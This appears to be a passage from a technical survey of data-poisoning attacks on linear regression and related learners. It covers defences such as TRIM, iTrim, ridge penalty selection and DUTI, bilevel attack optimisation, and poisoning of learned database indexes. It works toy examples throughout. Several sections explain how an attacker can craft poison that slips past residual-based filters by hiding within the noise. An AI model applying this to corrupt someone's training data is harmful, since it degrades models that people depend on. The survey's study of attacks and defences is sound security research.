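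They argue that a poisoning ratio of 0.02 is realistic for the Warfarin data, because its 59 contributors each supplied an average of 1.7% of the data. At that ratio, the median model's mean absolute error rose from 8.49 to 11.07, and the number of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the correct one fell by 21%.

Flip hardly changed Huber regression's error, which rose from 8.40 to 8.46. In the 2018 tests, OptP had raised the same method's error on house prices to almost 200 times the clean error. The poisoning rates differ, but leverage probably explains much of the contrast, since Flip's rows have the features of real patients and only their responses are extreme. Testing Huber regression against Flip alone would therefore wrongly suggest that it is robust to poisoning.

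### How many rows to discard

To measure how much TRIM depends on knowing the number of false rows, Müller and colleagues poisoned the three 2018 data sets with Flip at a ratio of 0.04 and gave TRIM assumed ratios from 0 to 0.10. Test error was lowest at the correct ratio and rose on either side of it. TRIM left false rows in the training set when the assumed ratio was too low and discarded genuine rows when it was too high. The discarded genuine rows were those that fitted worst, so the remaining data no longer represented the cases in the test set.

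Cross-validation, the obvious way to choose how many rows to discard, fails here because the data held out to check the error also contains poison. Müller and colleagues used the training loss instead. Their procedure, iTrim, runs TRIM repeatedly, discarding more rows each time, and measures how far the loss falls. The loss falls sharply while false rows remain and levels off once they are gone, because further discarding removes only ordinary noise.

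In the toy data, the attacker adds 25 copies of (1, 0) to the 100 clean rows, and the learner runs TRIM with different guesses.

| Rows discarded | Training MSE of kept rows | Slope | Test MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.114 | 0.571 | 0.0612 |
| 5 | 0.104 | 0.625 | 0.0469 |
| 10 | 0.090 | 0.690 | 0.0321 |
| 15 | 0.070 | 0.769 | 0.0178 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.870 | 0.0057 |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

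As rows are discarded, the training loss falls at an increasing rate until the last false row is gone, then stops falling. Discarding too many rows does no harm here because the clean points have no noise and no rare groups. It could be very harmful in the lake-view data.

iTrim picks the first value at which the training loss differs from that of the previous value by less than a threshold, which Müller and colleagues set at 0.001. In the table, that is 30 rows, one step more than necessary. The rule as they write it compares each value with the one before, so it can never choose zero. In their experiments the values ran from 0 to 0.14 in six equal steps counting both ends, and with these settings iTrim would discard at least 2.7% of the rows even from clean data. This is a small cost in most data sets, but the discarded rows may all come from the same rare group.

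Müller and colleagues then compared iTrim with TRIM on all 26 data sets, giving TRIM a fixed poisoning ratio of 0.14 to imitate a cautious defender. iTrim had the lower test error, mostly when the true ratio was far below 0.14, and the gap narrowed as the true ratio rose towards 0.10. On the Warfarin data, iTrim brought the median error back to 8.51, and no model ended more than 3% above its clean error. The average run took 1.6 minutes.

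The defence's weak point is its threshold. Thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.05 worked about equally well, but Müller and colleagues tested this only on the data sets they used to evaluate the defence, and against a single attack whose rows all have very large residuals. Discarding a share s of the rows, each with residual r, lowers the mean squared error by roughly s·r². With steps of 0.028 and a threshold of 0.001, discarding false rows with residuals below about 0.19, which is considerable on a scale from 0 to 1, would not lower the error enough to reach the threshold. An attacker who knew the rule could accept smaller residuals and add more rows.

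*Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues, 2020) looks for false rows by the shape of the data around them rather than by their residuals. It uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. The dimensionality is 1 for points spread along a line, where the number grows in proportion to the distance, and 2 for points spread over a plane, where it grows with the square of the distance. The paper's measure, N-LID, compares a row's local intrinsic dimensionality with that of its neighbours. The learner then fits a weighted regression that gives less weight to rows that deviate, so it doesn't have to discard a fixed number. *Closing the BIG-LID*, a follow-up with the same lead author, applies the idea to nonlinear regression and first picks out the rows with the most influence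 on validation error. Comparing rows with their neighbours can miss false rows if an attacker places many of them close together, because most of a false row's neighbours are then also false and it may not deviate from them.

### Why a fixed ridge penalty misstates the risk

Ridge regression was among the models whose error roughly doubled under Flip at a ratio of 0.04. Müller and colleagues had chosen its penalty by cross-validation on the poisoned rows. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023; journal version November 2024) asked how much protection the penalty could give if the learner instead chose it using a small set of trusted data. They criticize earlier attacks, such as that of Xiao and colleagues, for keeping the penalty constant regardless of the amount of poison.

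A version of the toy data with half the slope shows what goes wrong. Let the clean rows follow y = x/2, and let the attacker add 25 rows to 100. A row at (1, 1) lies 0.5 above the line and a row at (1, 0) lies 0.5 below it, so for OLS the two are equally harmful. The ridge slope for 25 rows at (1, 1) is

w = (n/6 + p) / (n/3 + p + Nλ/2)

where N = n + p. Setting w to 0.5 and solving gives λ = 2p/N, which is twice the poisoning rate. At 20%, a penalty of 0.4 cancels the attack exactly. The table shows the test MSE for this penalty, for no penalty, and for a learner who picks the best λ with trusted data after the attack.

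| Penalty | No poison | 25 rows at (1, 1) | 25 rows at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 |
| λ = 0.4 | 0.0117 | 0 | 0.0300 |
| Re-selected with trusted data | 0 | 0 | 0.0153 |

Evaluating the attack at (1, 1) with λ fixed at zero, its best value on clean data, would overstate the danger, because re-selecting λ removes the damage. Fixing λ at 0.4 in advance would harm a clean model nearly as much as the attack could have, and would double the damage from rows at (1, 0).

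In the right-hand column, the method fails because a ridge penalty can only pull the slope towards zero, and rows at (1, 0) already pull it that way. The best penalty is therefore zero, and the full damage remains. On the original toy data with slope 1, the most harmful rows are also at (1, 0), so re-selecting λ gives no protection.

The learner needs trusted data to choose λ because poisoned validation data bias the choice towards the poisoned model. If a fifth of the validation rows are also at (1, 1), the slope with the lowest validation error is the poisoned OLS slope of 0.714, and the learner will choose λ = 0. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation has the same defect, since every split contains poisoned data.

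### An attacker who expects the penalty to change

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues wrote the attack so that it takes the learner's response into account:

minimize over λ, maximize over D_p: W(θ*), where θ* minimizes L(D ∪ D_p, λ, θ)

Here W is the error on the trusted validation set, which they assume the attacker also knows. The learner chooses λ to lower W, and the attacker chooses the poison to raise it. Both choices affect W through the trained model θ*.

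Finding an exact solution is intractable for most models, so the method uses gradients to optimize both the poison and λ. After each change to either, the algorithm trains the model for a limited number of steps. It then works backwards through those steps to calculate how the validation error depends on each poisoning point and on λ. It adjusts the poison to increase the error and λ to reduce it, then repeats the process. The attacker flips the labels of copied rows at the start and optimizes only the features. Like OptP, the method can fail to find the best attack.

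Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers, not on regression with a numerical response. For logistic regression they used three pairs of image classes, such as the handwritten digits 0 and 8, with 5,000 training images for each pair. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 of those images, or 35%. The trusted set had 500 images for two of the pairs and 1,000 for the third. They repeated each experiment ten times with different splits and computed a separate attack for each way of setting the penalty.

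With no penalty, or with a penalty chosen by cross-validation on clean data, the test error rose steeply as poison was added. A very large fixed penalty kept the rise moderate, but the model underfitted when there was no attack, especially on colour photographs. A penalty re-selected as the share of poison changed did about as well as no penalty on clean data, and about as well as the very large one under heavy poisoning. The selected penalty strength, λ, rose with the share of poison and then levelled off, so the penalty could compensate for the attack only up to a point. LASSO and ridge penalties gave similar protection.

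They also checked which pixels had the largest weights. These pixels overlapped less with the clean model's as poison increased, and the overlap was smaller without a penalty. Xiao and colleagues' attack on LASSO's feature selection assumed a constant penalty, so their result looks too pessimistic for a learner with trusted data.

How far these findings apply to linear regression depends on whether the poison makes the weights larger or smaller. In the image experiments, poison enlarged the weights of an unpenalized model, which a penalty counteracts. The same could happen in a regression with many features that have little true effect, because an attacker can do harm by giving them large false weights. But a penalty can't undo the damage when the attacker's best move is to hide a real effect, as with the rows at (1, 0) or the false lake-view houses priced at zero. A learner can't know in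 advance which kind of attack it will face, and an attacker who knows that the learner will re-select λ has good reason to choose the kind that a penalty can't undo.

More trusted data did not always help the defence. With the re-selected penalty, a smaller trusted set gave a lower test error on two of the three image tasks and a higher one on the third. The attacker also knows the trusted set, so a larger one gives the attacker a better estimate of what will harm the model on new cases. Without a penalty, a larger set made the attack stronger on two tasks and had little effect on the third.

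A learner with trusted rows can also fit a model to those rows alone. The image models had 784 or more inputs and at most 1,000 trusted images, too few to train a good model from scratch, but a linear regression with ten features needs far fewer rows. With 500 trusted rows, OLS has an expected test error only about 2% above that of the true coefficients, and an attacker confined to the untrusted data cannot affect it.

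## How near the computed attacks come to the worst case, 2021 to 2026

OptP follows a gradient and stops at a local maximum, where no small change to its poisoned rows raises the error. A better search might therefore find rows that break a defence that withstood OptP. From 2020 onwards, several groups tried stronger optimization methods on the same problem, and for a few special cases they proved how much damage is possible.

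A ridge penalty makes the learner's problem strictly convex, but the attacker's problem stays non-convex. In the learner's optimality condition, each poisoning row contributes the term x(w·x + b − y). The attacker's features x multiply the weights w and then multiply the result again, so the combinations of features and weights that satisfy the condition form a curved set, and averaging two valid combinations generally gives an invalid one. The attacker also maximizes a squared error, which is convex in the weights, and a convex function can have separate maxima at different edges of the allowed range.

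The toy data contain such a trap. Suppose the learner uses λ = 0.1 and no intercept, and the attacker adds 25 rows to 100. If all 25 added rows are at (0, 1), the test MSE is 0.0083, and no small move of those rows raises it. Placing them all at (1, 0) instead gives a test MSE of 0.078, more than nine times as high.

With an upper bound on the damage, an attacker or defender would know when to stop searching. Without the penalty, the toy slope is (33.3 + Σx_p·y_p) / (33.3 + Σx_p²). Wherever the attacker places 25 rows in the unit square, the numerator cannot fall below 33.3 and the denominator cannot exceed 58.3, so the slope cannot fall below 0.571. Placing all 25 rows at (1, 0) gives exactly that slope, and raising the slope does much less harm, so no better attack exists. When the bound is higher than the damage from the best known attack, the worst case is somewhere between the two.

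### One row, solved exactly

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, found the exact optimum for an attacker who adds one row to shift one chosen coefficient. Such an attacker might want to make a risk factor look irrelevant or reverse the sign of its estimated effect. The attacker sees all the data, and the vector formed by the added row's features and response can have length at most η.

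Refitting OLS changes the chosen coefficient by a ratio of two quadratic functions of the new row. Li and colleagues rescale the unknowns so that the denominator disappears, which leaves one quadratic function to minimize under one quadratic constraint. Problems of this form have a hidden convex structure, and an eigenvector gives the solution. Let A = (XᵀX)⁻¹, let a be the column of A that belongs to the chosen coefficient, and let w₀ be the clean weights. With G = (2(I + η²A))^(−1/2), c = Ga and h = Gw₀, the largest possible decrease in the coefficient is

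η² (c·h + ‖c‖ √(½ + ‖h‖²))

For the 100 toy rows and η = 1, this gives 0.0353. The best row is near (0.92, −0.39). The row (1, 0) has the same length but lowers the slope by only 0.029. The formula also applies to ridge regression with a small change to A, but not to the box [0,1], which constrains each variable separately.

If the attacker also wants the other coefficients to stay nearly unchanged, the objective becomes a ratio of fourth-degree polynomials. Li and colleagues solve this with a sequence of convex approximations, and in their examples a very short sequence reached the global optimum.

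They also consider an attacker who adds a rank-one matrix to the existing features, for example to rewrite one column or one row. If the attacker's budget is at least the smallest singular value of the feature matrix, the attacker can move the coefficient without limit. On the toy data that value is 5.8, and the attack shrinks every x towards 0, which sends the slope to infinity. For smaller budgets, their algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a critical point, which may not be the global optimum.

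### Handing the problem to a solver

Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues (2021), in *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, returned to the case of many added rows. They replaced the learner's training problem with its optimality conditions and treated the weights as extra unknowns, which turns two nested problems into one. KNITRO, a commercial solver, then adjusts the rows and the weights together. It can place all the poisoning rows at once or in batches, treating each finished batch as part of the training data. On two data sets, both versions did more damage than an earlier benchmark attack. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues describe the benchmark as gradient-based and report that the advantage held in almost all cases. However, KNITRO finds only local optima.

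Şuvak and colleagues optimized only the numerical features. They also tried treating the 0/1 columns of categorical features as continuous and rounding the result, but this brought no further improvement. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, made the choice of categories part of the optimization problem. Each 0/1 column becomes a binary variable, and the attacker maximizes the MSE on the clean training rows.

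Their practical algorithm alternates between optimizing the two kinds of feature. For numerical features, it improves on the batch method, which optimizes each batch without accounting for the poisoning rows still to be added. The new version starts with all the poisoning rows in place, then re-optimizes one batch at a time while holding the others fixed.

The method chooses categories using the fitted weights. For each poisoning row, it first picks the highest-weight category in every categorical feature, which makes the prediction as high as possible. It then tries the lowest-weight categories and keeps whichever choice puts the prediction further from the row's response, provided the attack improves. It refits the ridge model after each row and finally optimizes the numerical features again. This rule favours large residuals but ignores how many clean rows have each category, even though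 a poisoning row has more leverage when its category is rare.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues tested the algorithm on the house-price and Warfarin data with 300 clean training rows and poisoning levels of 4% to 20%. They started from copied rows with responses flipped to the boundary, and averaged the results over ten runs. The table gives the test MSE with all features included.

| Poison | Houses, Şuvak | Houses, new | Gain | Warfarin, Şuvak | Warfarin, new | Gain |
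|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.0118 | 0.0125 | 5.2% | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 3.6% |
| 8% | 0.0154 | 0.0163 | 6.0% | 0.0073 | 0.0075 | 2.7% |
| 12% | 0.0191 | 0.0201 | 5.5% | 0.0122 | 0.0124 | 1.9% |
| 16% | 0.0241 | 0.0251 | 4.0% | 0.0183 | 0.0186 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.0290 | 0.0304 | 4.6% | 0.0254 | 0.0257 | 1.2% |

Categorical features account for only part of these gains. On the house data, which has 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, the better batch method alone raised the training MSE by 6.0% at the 8% level, and the full algorithm by 8.8%. On the Warfarin data, which has 3 numerical and 38 categorical features, the batch method added almost nothing, so nearly all of the gain came from the categorical features.

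The strength of the penalty matters more. When cross-validation chose λ, the new attack's gains over the older one stayed below 10%. With a weaker penalty of λ = 0.1 on the house data, the new attack produced a test MSE 11% to 31% higher than the older one did, and a training MSE 22% to 36% higher. A weaker penalty lets an attacker raise the error further, and the older attack exploited this less fully than the new one.

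These formulations rely on the ridge problem having exactly one solution, but other learners can have ties. If the attacker adds 50 copies of (1, 0) to the toy data and the learner minimizes absolute residuals, every slope from 0 to 1 gives the same total of 50, so the damage depends on how the learner breaks the tie. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) covers convex learners of this kind. "Optimistic" means that ties go the way the upper-level player prefers, and an attacker here would prefer a slope of 0. The method smooths the learner's problem with two small added terms and follows gradients sampled at nearby points. The paper proves convergence to stationary points under local conditions. This extends the attack to more learners, but a stationary point can be a poor local peak, so the proof does not show how close the attack comes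 to the worst case.

### What global solvers have certified

A global solver can in principle determine how close a computed attack comes to the worst case. It divides the ranges of the unknowns into smaller and smaller boxes. In each box, it replaces every product of unknowns with linear bounds, which gives an upper limit on the damage there. It then discards any box whose limit is below the damage done by the best attack found so far.

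This worked for Guedes-Ayala and colleagues only with a single poisoning row and no more than two features of each type. With up to three rows, the solver Gurobi improved its solutions very slowly, and its first attacks were no better than those from local optimization of the numerical features alone. On data sets of the usual size, Gurobi never got past its first linear approximation. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues say they do not know how close their attacks are to the optimum.

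The method also needs finite ranges for the regression weights, which have no natural limits. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derived ranges from the clean data, but the printed theorem has errors. It uses the largest singular value of the clean features where the proof needs the smallest, and its range for the intercept is valid only if the features average zero. On the toy data with an intercept and the row (1, 0) added, that range runs from 0.495 to 0.505, but the fitted intercept is 0.02. A solver that used such a range would exclude the learner's real fit, making its upper bound worthless.

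Results for logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes, indicate how tight a valid bound can be. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) rewrote the attacker's problem so that its only non-convex part is products of two bounded unknowns. They ran the solver SCIP for an hour on each of 128 combinations of data set, amount of poison and formulation, and it never proved an attack optimal. With their best formulations, the upper bound on the clean training loss was 4% to 78% higher than the loss from the best attack found. For data on forged banknotes with 5% poison, for example, the best attack produced a total loss of 210 and the bound was 249.

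Loose bounds probably explain much of that gap, because formulations that produced very different bounds mostly found attacks of almost the same strength. On a data set of spam emails with 20% poison, a local search of about ten seconds reached an average loss of 998 over five splits, and the best attack from the hour-long runs reached 999 on one of those splits. This agreement suggests that the attacks are good, but all the searches could have missed the same stronger attack.

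### Keys in a database index

Much tighter results exist for learned database indexes, a practical problem with a single feature. A database index uses a record's key, such as an account number, to find where the record is stored. A learned index sorts the keys, numbers them 1 to n, and fits a regression that predicts each key's position. This is a regression on the cumulative distribution function of the keys. A lookup starts at the predicted position and searches outwards, so prediction errors slow it down.

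The attacker inserts extra keys but cannot choose their responses, because each key's response is its position in the sorted order. Each insertion also raises the position of every larger key by one. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution*, assume that the attacker knows all the keys and inserts unused whole numbers between the smallest and the largest. They measure damage as the MSE of the best line through all the keys, including the attacker's, as in Nopt.

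They proved that the best place to insert a single key is always next to an existing key. As the new key moves through the gap between two neighbours, only its own x changes, and all positions stay the same. Over such a gap the error rises, falls, or falls and then rises, so its maximum is at one end. The attacker therefore has at most 2(n − 1) places to check. Kornaropoulos and colleagues had used this search in 2022 without a proof.

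To add several poisoning keys, Kornaropoulos and colleagues repeatedly added the best single key. They reported that this greedy method matched an exhaustive search on every data set they tried, but Sato and colleagues found a counterexample with the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39.

| Inserted keys | MSE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.128 |
| 12 (best single key) | 0.298 |
| 12 and 10 (greedy) | 0.560 |
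| 37 and 38 (best pair) | 0.602 |

The greedy method starts with 12 because it beats 37 by a tiny margin, and it never reconsiders that choice.

In an optimal attack, every inserted key is adjacent to an existing key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other inserted keys. For 50 keys and five insertions, this leaves about 88 million candidate attacks, few enough to check every one. Across 3,000 such small cases, drawn from three synthetic and three real sources of keys, the greedy attack always reached at least 93.3% of the true maximum.

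For larger cases, Sato and colleagues derived an upper bound in two steps. They first let the attacker insert duplicates of existing keys, which can only help the attacker. They then reversed the order of play, so that the slope comes first and the poison second:

max over poison, min over slope ≤ min over slope, max over poison

For a fixed slope, the worst poison sits either entirely on one key or entirely on the two end keys. The error for each choice is a quadratic function of the slope, so the bound is the minimum, over all slopes, of the largest of these errors. Computing it takes less time than running the greedy attack.

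With 1,000 keys, the bound was on average 1.03 times the error from the greedy attack and never more than 1.25 times. With other numbers of keys, the ratio reached about 1.6. Some of this gap arises because the greedy attack does not always do the most damage possible. With 1,000 keys, an attack that uses only the two ends and one block in between did up to 16% more damage. This attack matched the true maximum in all 3,000 small cases, but Sato and colleagues constructed examples in which it falls short.

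They also found that, at the 20% level, computed poison keys made lookups up to 1.6 times slower, while poison keys drawn at random from the same range had almost no effect.

### The size of the gap

Nobody has certified the worst case for a ridge regression with dozens of features, so on real data the only way to gauge how far an attack falls short of it is to see how much newer attacks improve on that attack. Newer attacks improve on the 2021 bilevel attack mostly by less than 10%, and by up to about a third when the penalty is weak, so the 2021 attack fell short by at least these amounts. For linear classifiers, *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) reports that a heuristic needing little computation matched and sometimes beat more computationally demanding attacks on the attacker's own objective, much as StatP sometimes beat OptP on regression.

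Where the maximum is known, the gap between it and the computed attacks depends heavily on the model. On the toy data without an intercept, the four versions of gradient ascent produce a test MSE of 0.016 to 0.036, about 26% to 59% of the maximum of 0.061. With an intercept, gradient ascent starting from boundary-flipped responses moves the poisoned rows to (1, 0) and (0, 1), where they do almost as much damage as 25 copies of (1, 0).

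Fixing the responses in advance, as the bilevel attacks do, weakens the attack in the same pattern. Without an intercept, even the best possible features for boundary-flipped responses give a test MSE of only 0.025, because the best position for the rows with a response of 1 is x = 0, where they have no influence on the slope. With an intercept, those rows do nearly as much harm as the others.

A shortfall of this size changes little for an undefended learner. Even a factor of four is small compared with the factor of about 73 between the best computed rows and uniformly random ones on the same data. The shortfall can matter more for a defence that fails suddenly, as TRIM does on the toy data between α = 0.42 and α = 0.43. But these attacks and bounds all assume a learner who keeps every row. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues suggest adding the defence as a third level above the attacker and the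 learner, but leave this to future work. That problem is harder than the two-level one their solver could not finish.

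## Poisoning points hidden inside the noise

The attacks on regression described so far aim only to do damage, and most of their poisoned rows lie far from the clean fit, so a defence that checks for large residuals can find them. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argued that a realistic attacker also wants to avoid notice, because a learner who detects poison may throw away the whole training set. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) had already applied this idea to classifiers in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, where they built three attacks that get past common filters, including those based on nearest neighbours and on training loss.

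The attacker does not know which defence the learner uses, so the new attack relies on a general measure of how suspicious a row looks rather than targeting a particular filter. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues accept that an attacker who knew the defence might do more harm, so their results are a lower bound on what hidden poison can do.

### Damage minus risk

The attacker solves

maximize over D_p: κ·L(D_val, θ*) − (1 − κ)·R(D_p), where θ* minimizes L(D ∪ D_p, θ)

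L is half the mean squared error, D_val is a clean validation set, and R measures the risk of detection. The damage weight κ runs from 0 to 1. At κ = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, as in the older attacks, and at κ = 0 only about staying hidden.

The obvious choice for R, the squared residual of the poisoning points from the clean fit, leaves the attacker choosing between two extremes. On the toy data, if all the false rows are at x = 1 with residual r, both R and the damage are proportional to r². The objective is then a multiple of r², so the attacker does best by placing the rows either at the edge of the range or exactly on the clean line.

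Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead multiply two losses:

R(D_p) = L(D_p, θ₊) · L(D_p, θ₋)

Here θ₊ and θ₋ are the clean model with its intercept raised and lowered by σ, the standard deviation of the clean model's residuals. For a single row with residual r from the clean fit, this gives

R = (r² − σ²)² / 4

The risk is zero when the row lies exactly one standard deviation from the clean line, and it grows with the fourth power of r further out. The formula for R favours points near the bounds of this interval and penalizes points on the line, which suits the attacker because a row on the clean line does no harm. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead describe R as penalizing points near the bounds.

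Because each loss is an average over a batch of rows, R also pushes the batch to one side of the line. If every row lies one standard deviation below the line, R is zero. If half lie below and half above, R is σ⁴, four times its value when every row is on the line. A one-sided batch pulls the fit harder than a balanced one, so on the toy data this push does not weaken the attack.

The two terms can differ greatly in size, in which case κ has little effect. In a synthetic example, the false rows jumped from far outliers at κ = 1 to inliers at κ = 0.6 and hardly moved as κ fell further. To correct this, the attacker divides each term by a reference value. For R, this is its largest value in a run with κ = 1. For the damage, it is the validation loss of the model trained on the data as poisoned so far, which the attacker recalculates before each new batch. With this change, the false rows moved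 smoothly towards the clean data as κ fell.

The meaning of κ depends on the set-up, even with the normalization that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say makes it interpretable. Suppose the clean toy responses have Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the attacker places the first batch at x = 1 below the line. If the batch adds five rows to 100 clean ones, the normalized objective is largest at r² = 0.01 + 0.278κ/(1 − κ), unless that value falls outside the allowed range. With 25 added rows, the coefficient rises from 0.278 to 3.0. The table gives the resulting distance from the clean line in standard deviations of the noise.

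| κ | Batch of 5 | Batch of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 10 (edge of the range) |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

The same κ can therefore describe a well-hidden row or an obvious outlier. In the experiments on real data, every batch was 7.5% of the training set, which removes variation due to relative batch size but not variation due to the noise level.

### What hiding costs the attacker

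To see the price of staying hidden, keep the noise of 0.1 and let the attacker add 25 rows at x = 1, two standard deviations below the line, to 100 clean rows. Each false row is then at (1, 0.8), and the fitted slope is on average

w = (33.3 + 25 × 0.8) / (33.3 + 25) = 0.914

The 25 hidden rows move the slope by 0.086, which adds 0.086²/3, or about 0.0024, to the test MSE. Copies of (1, 0) move the slope five times as far and add 0.0612, so hiding reduces the damage by a factor of 25. Three copies of (1, 0) would do about as much harm as the 25 hidden rows.

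More hidden rows cannot make up the difference, because at this distance the slope stays above 0.8 and the added error below 0.0133 however many the attacker adds. But even the 25 rows raise the error on new cases by about 24%, because the noise variance is only 0.01. This percentage depends on α and on the distance in standard deviations, not on the noise level, so an attacker who must stay within two standard deviations can add more error in absolute terms when the data is noisier.

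The 25 hidden rows also do 38 times as much damage as random errors of the same size would. If the rows had random positions and residuals of 0.2 in random directions, their effects would mostly cancel, and the added error would average about 0.00006. The ratio between the two grows with n because random errors cancel better in larger samples.

Hiding the false rows inside the noise helps them evade TRIM. They lie 0.2 below the true line but only 0.114 from the fitted line, because they pull the fit towards themselves. About 31% of the genuine rows have larger residuals. If n is large and TRIM is given the number of false rows, it discards a quarter of the genuine rows and none of the false ones.

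Most of the discarded rows lie above the line at its right-hand end, so the slope falls to 0.873 after one refit and settles at 0.862. The added error is 0.0064, 2.6 times what it was without a defence. Restarts do not help, because even a run started from the true line ends at the same slope. An exact search would not recover the true line either, because the true line has a higher trimmed loss than the wrong fit. TRIM does recover the true slope when the poisoning points are copies of (1, 0) at the same α.

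The attacker is also more cautious than necessary, because the risk measure R uses residuals from the clean line. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify this by assuming that the defender sets detection thresholds on clean data. A learner who has only the poisoned data sees smaller residuals, as the toy calculation shows.

*Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (Carnerero Cano, 2024), a thesis that contains earlier forms of the attack, defines a model's "poisonability" as the number of poisoning points at which the poisoned model has the same mean error on clean points as on poisoning points. Most defences assume that poisoning points fit worse than clean ones, but this is no longer true past that number.

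On the toy data with noise of 0.1, poisoned rows at (1, 0) have the same mean squared residual as the clean rows when the poisoning rate reaches 36%. For poisoned rows at (1, 0.8), this happens at 21%. Poisoned rows only one standard deviation below the line fit better than the average clean row from the start. TRIM can fail before the averages are equal because it compares individual rows, and some clean rows always have large residuals.

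### Tests on four data sets

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances.

| Data | Training rows | Features | Trusted rows for DUTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 3,361 | 88 | 101 |
| Heart Disease | 1,599 | 28 | 48 |
| Boston Housing | 253 | 13 | 8 |
| Appliances | 9,868 | 16 | 296 |

They varied the poisoning rate from 0 to 45% in steps of 7.5 percentage points and averaged the results over ten random splits. The false rows started as copies of clean ones and replaced clean rows, so the training set stayed the same size. They set the ridge penalty to zero because cross-validation had chosen very small values. They trained the models with 30 to 70 steps of gradient descent from zero weights. Stopping early shrinks the weights somewhat, as a ridge penalty does, so the models were not quite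 OLS fits.

They compared each defence with an undefended model through the test defence gain:

gain = 100 × (error without defence − error with defence) / error without defence

A negative gain means that the learner would have done better with no defence. Negative gains have no limit, but positive gains do, because even a perfect defence cannot remove the ordinary noise. The largest possible gain is about 20% for the hidden rows at (1, 0.8), compared with 86% for copies of (1, 0). TRIM's gain against the hidden rows is about −31%.

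The paper plots the gains as curves and gives numbers for only a few thresholds. Without a defence, test error rose with κ, as expected. Even at κ = 1, where the attacker does not try to hide, some defences helped only at low poisoning rates (for example, below 15%) and did harm at higher rates. At κ = 0.1, the gain was negative for most defences. Huber regression did poorly at every κ on all datasets except Appliances.

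In most cases, TRIM, Proda and SEVER (which discards rows with outlying gradients) worked well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues hypothesize that at high rates the fit moves so far towards the poisoned rows that they no longer stand out. The toy calculations support this hypothesis.

The defences' settings make the negative gains harder to interpret. Some defences need the fraction of rows to discard to be set in advance. Because the poisoning rate went up to 45%, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set this fraction to 40% at every poisoning rate. When 7.5% of the rows are poisoned, such a defence must discard genuine rows amounting to at least 32.5% of the training set. When 45% are poisoned, it must keep some of the poisoned rows.

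Trimming too many rows can also increase the harm from hidden poison. In the toy example, where 20% of the rows are false, raising the share that TRIM discards from 20% to 40% changes its gain from about −31% to about −63%. Some of the measured harm may therefore come from the 40% setting rather than the attack alone. A learner that estimated the number of false rows, as iTrim does, might lose less, but the experiments do not include one.

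The tests also handicapped Proda by using random groups of only five rows. That is fewer than the number of features in any of the four data sets and far fewer than Wen and colleagues had found necessary, so the tests show little about how Proda performs when used as its designers intended.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested the attack on neural networks with hidden layers of 32 and 8 units, using the loan and heart disease data. The attack increased the networks' errors more than those of the linear models, and the defences generally helped less.

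### Checking against trusted rows

The fifth defence in the comparison, DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), relies on a few rows that an expert has verified. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) designed it in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items* to find mislabelled data, including systematic errors that are consistent with one another and so do not look like outliers. It searches for the smallest change to the training responses that would make the trained model agree with the trusted rows.

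Let δᵢ be the proposed change to response yᵢ, and let the learner train on the changed responses. For regression with squared error, DUTI minimizes

(1/m) Σ cⱼ(ỹⱼ − f(x̃ⱼ))² + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ + δᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (γ/n) Σ |δᵢ|

The first sum covers the m trusted rows (x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ), each with a confidence cⱼ. The second requires the changed data to be consistent with the model trained on them. The third keeps most of the changes at exactly zero, as a LASSO penalty does with weights. DUTI starts with a large γ, so that it changes very few responses, then halves γ repeatedly and flags each row whose response it would change. It stops when the flagged rows exceed the number the expert is willing to check.

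On the noise-free toy data with 25 copies of (1, 0), a single trusted row at (1, 1) is enough to expose the attack. Raising the false responses from 0 to 1 restores the true slope and puts every row on the line. Raising genuine responses near x = 1 could restore the slope with nearly the same amount of change, but those rows would then lie off the line, which the second sum penalizes.

Zhang and colleagues tested DUTI on 100 points from a sine curve. They flipped the curve's second peak from positive to negative, which made 24 of the responses wrong, and gave DUTI three trusted points, all near one side of that peak. DUTI's top 25 suspects included errors throughout the peak. Two simpler methods, which ranked rows by their influence on the trusted points or by their distance from them, found only the errors near those points and missed half of the wrong responses. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues'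 description of DUTI, as finding the rows with the most influence on validation error, better fits the influence ranking.

DUTI generally did well in the 2026 tests, except on Boston Housing. Boston Housing was probably the exception because it had only 8 trusted rows for 13 features, too few to determine the weights. Each of the other data sets had more trusted rows than features. The good result on Appliances is less impressive because its 296 trusted rows were enough to fit a model with 16 features on their own, and Zhang and colleagues meant DUTI for cases with too few trusted rows to do that.

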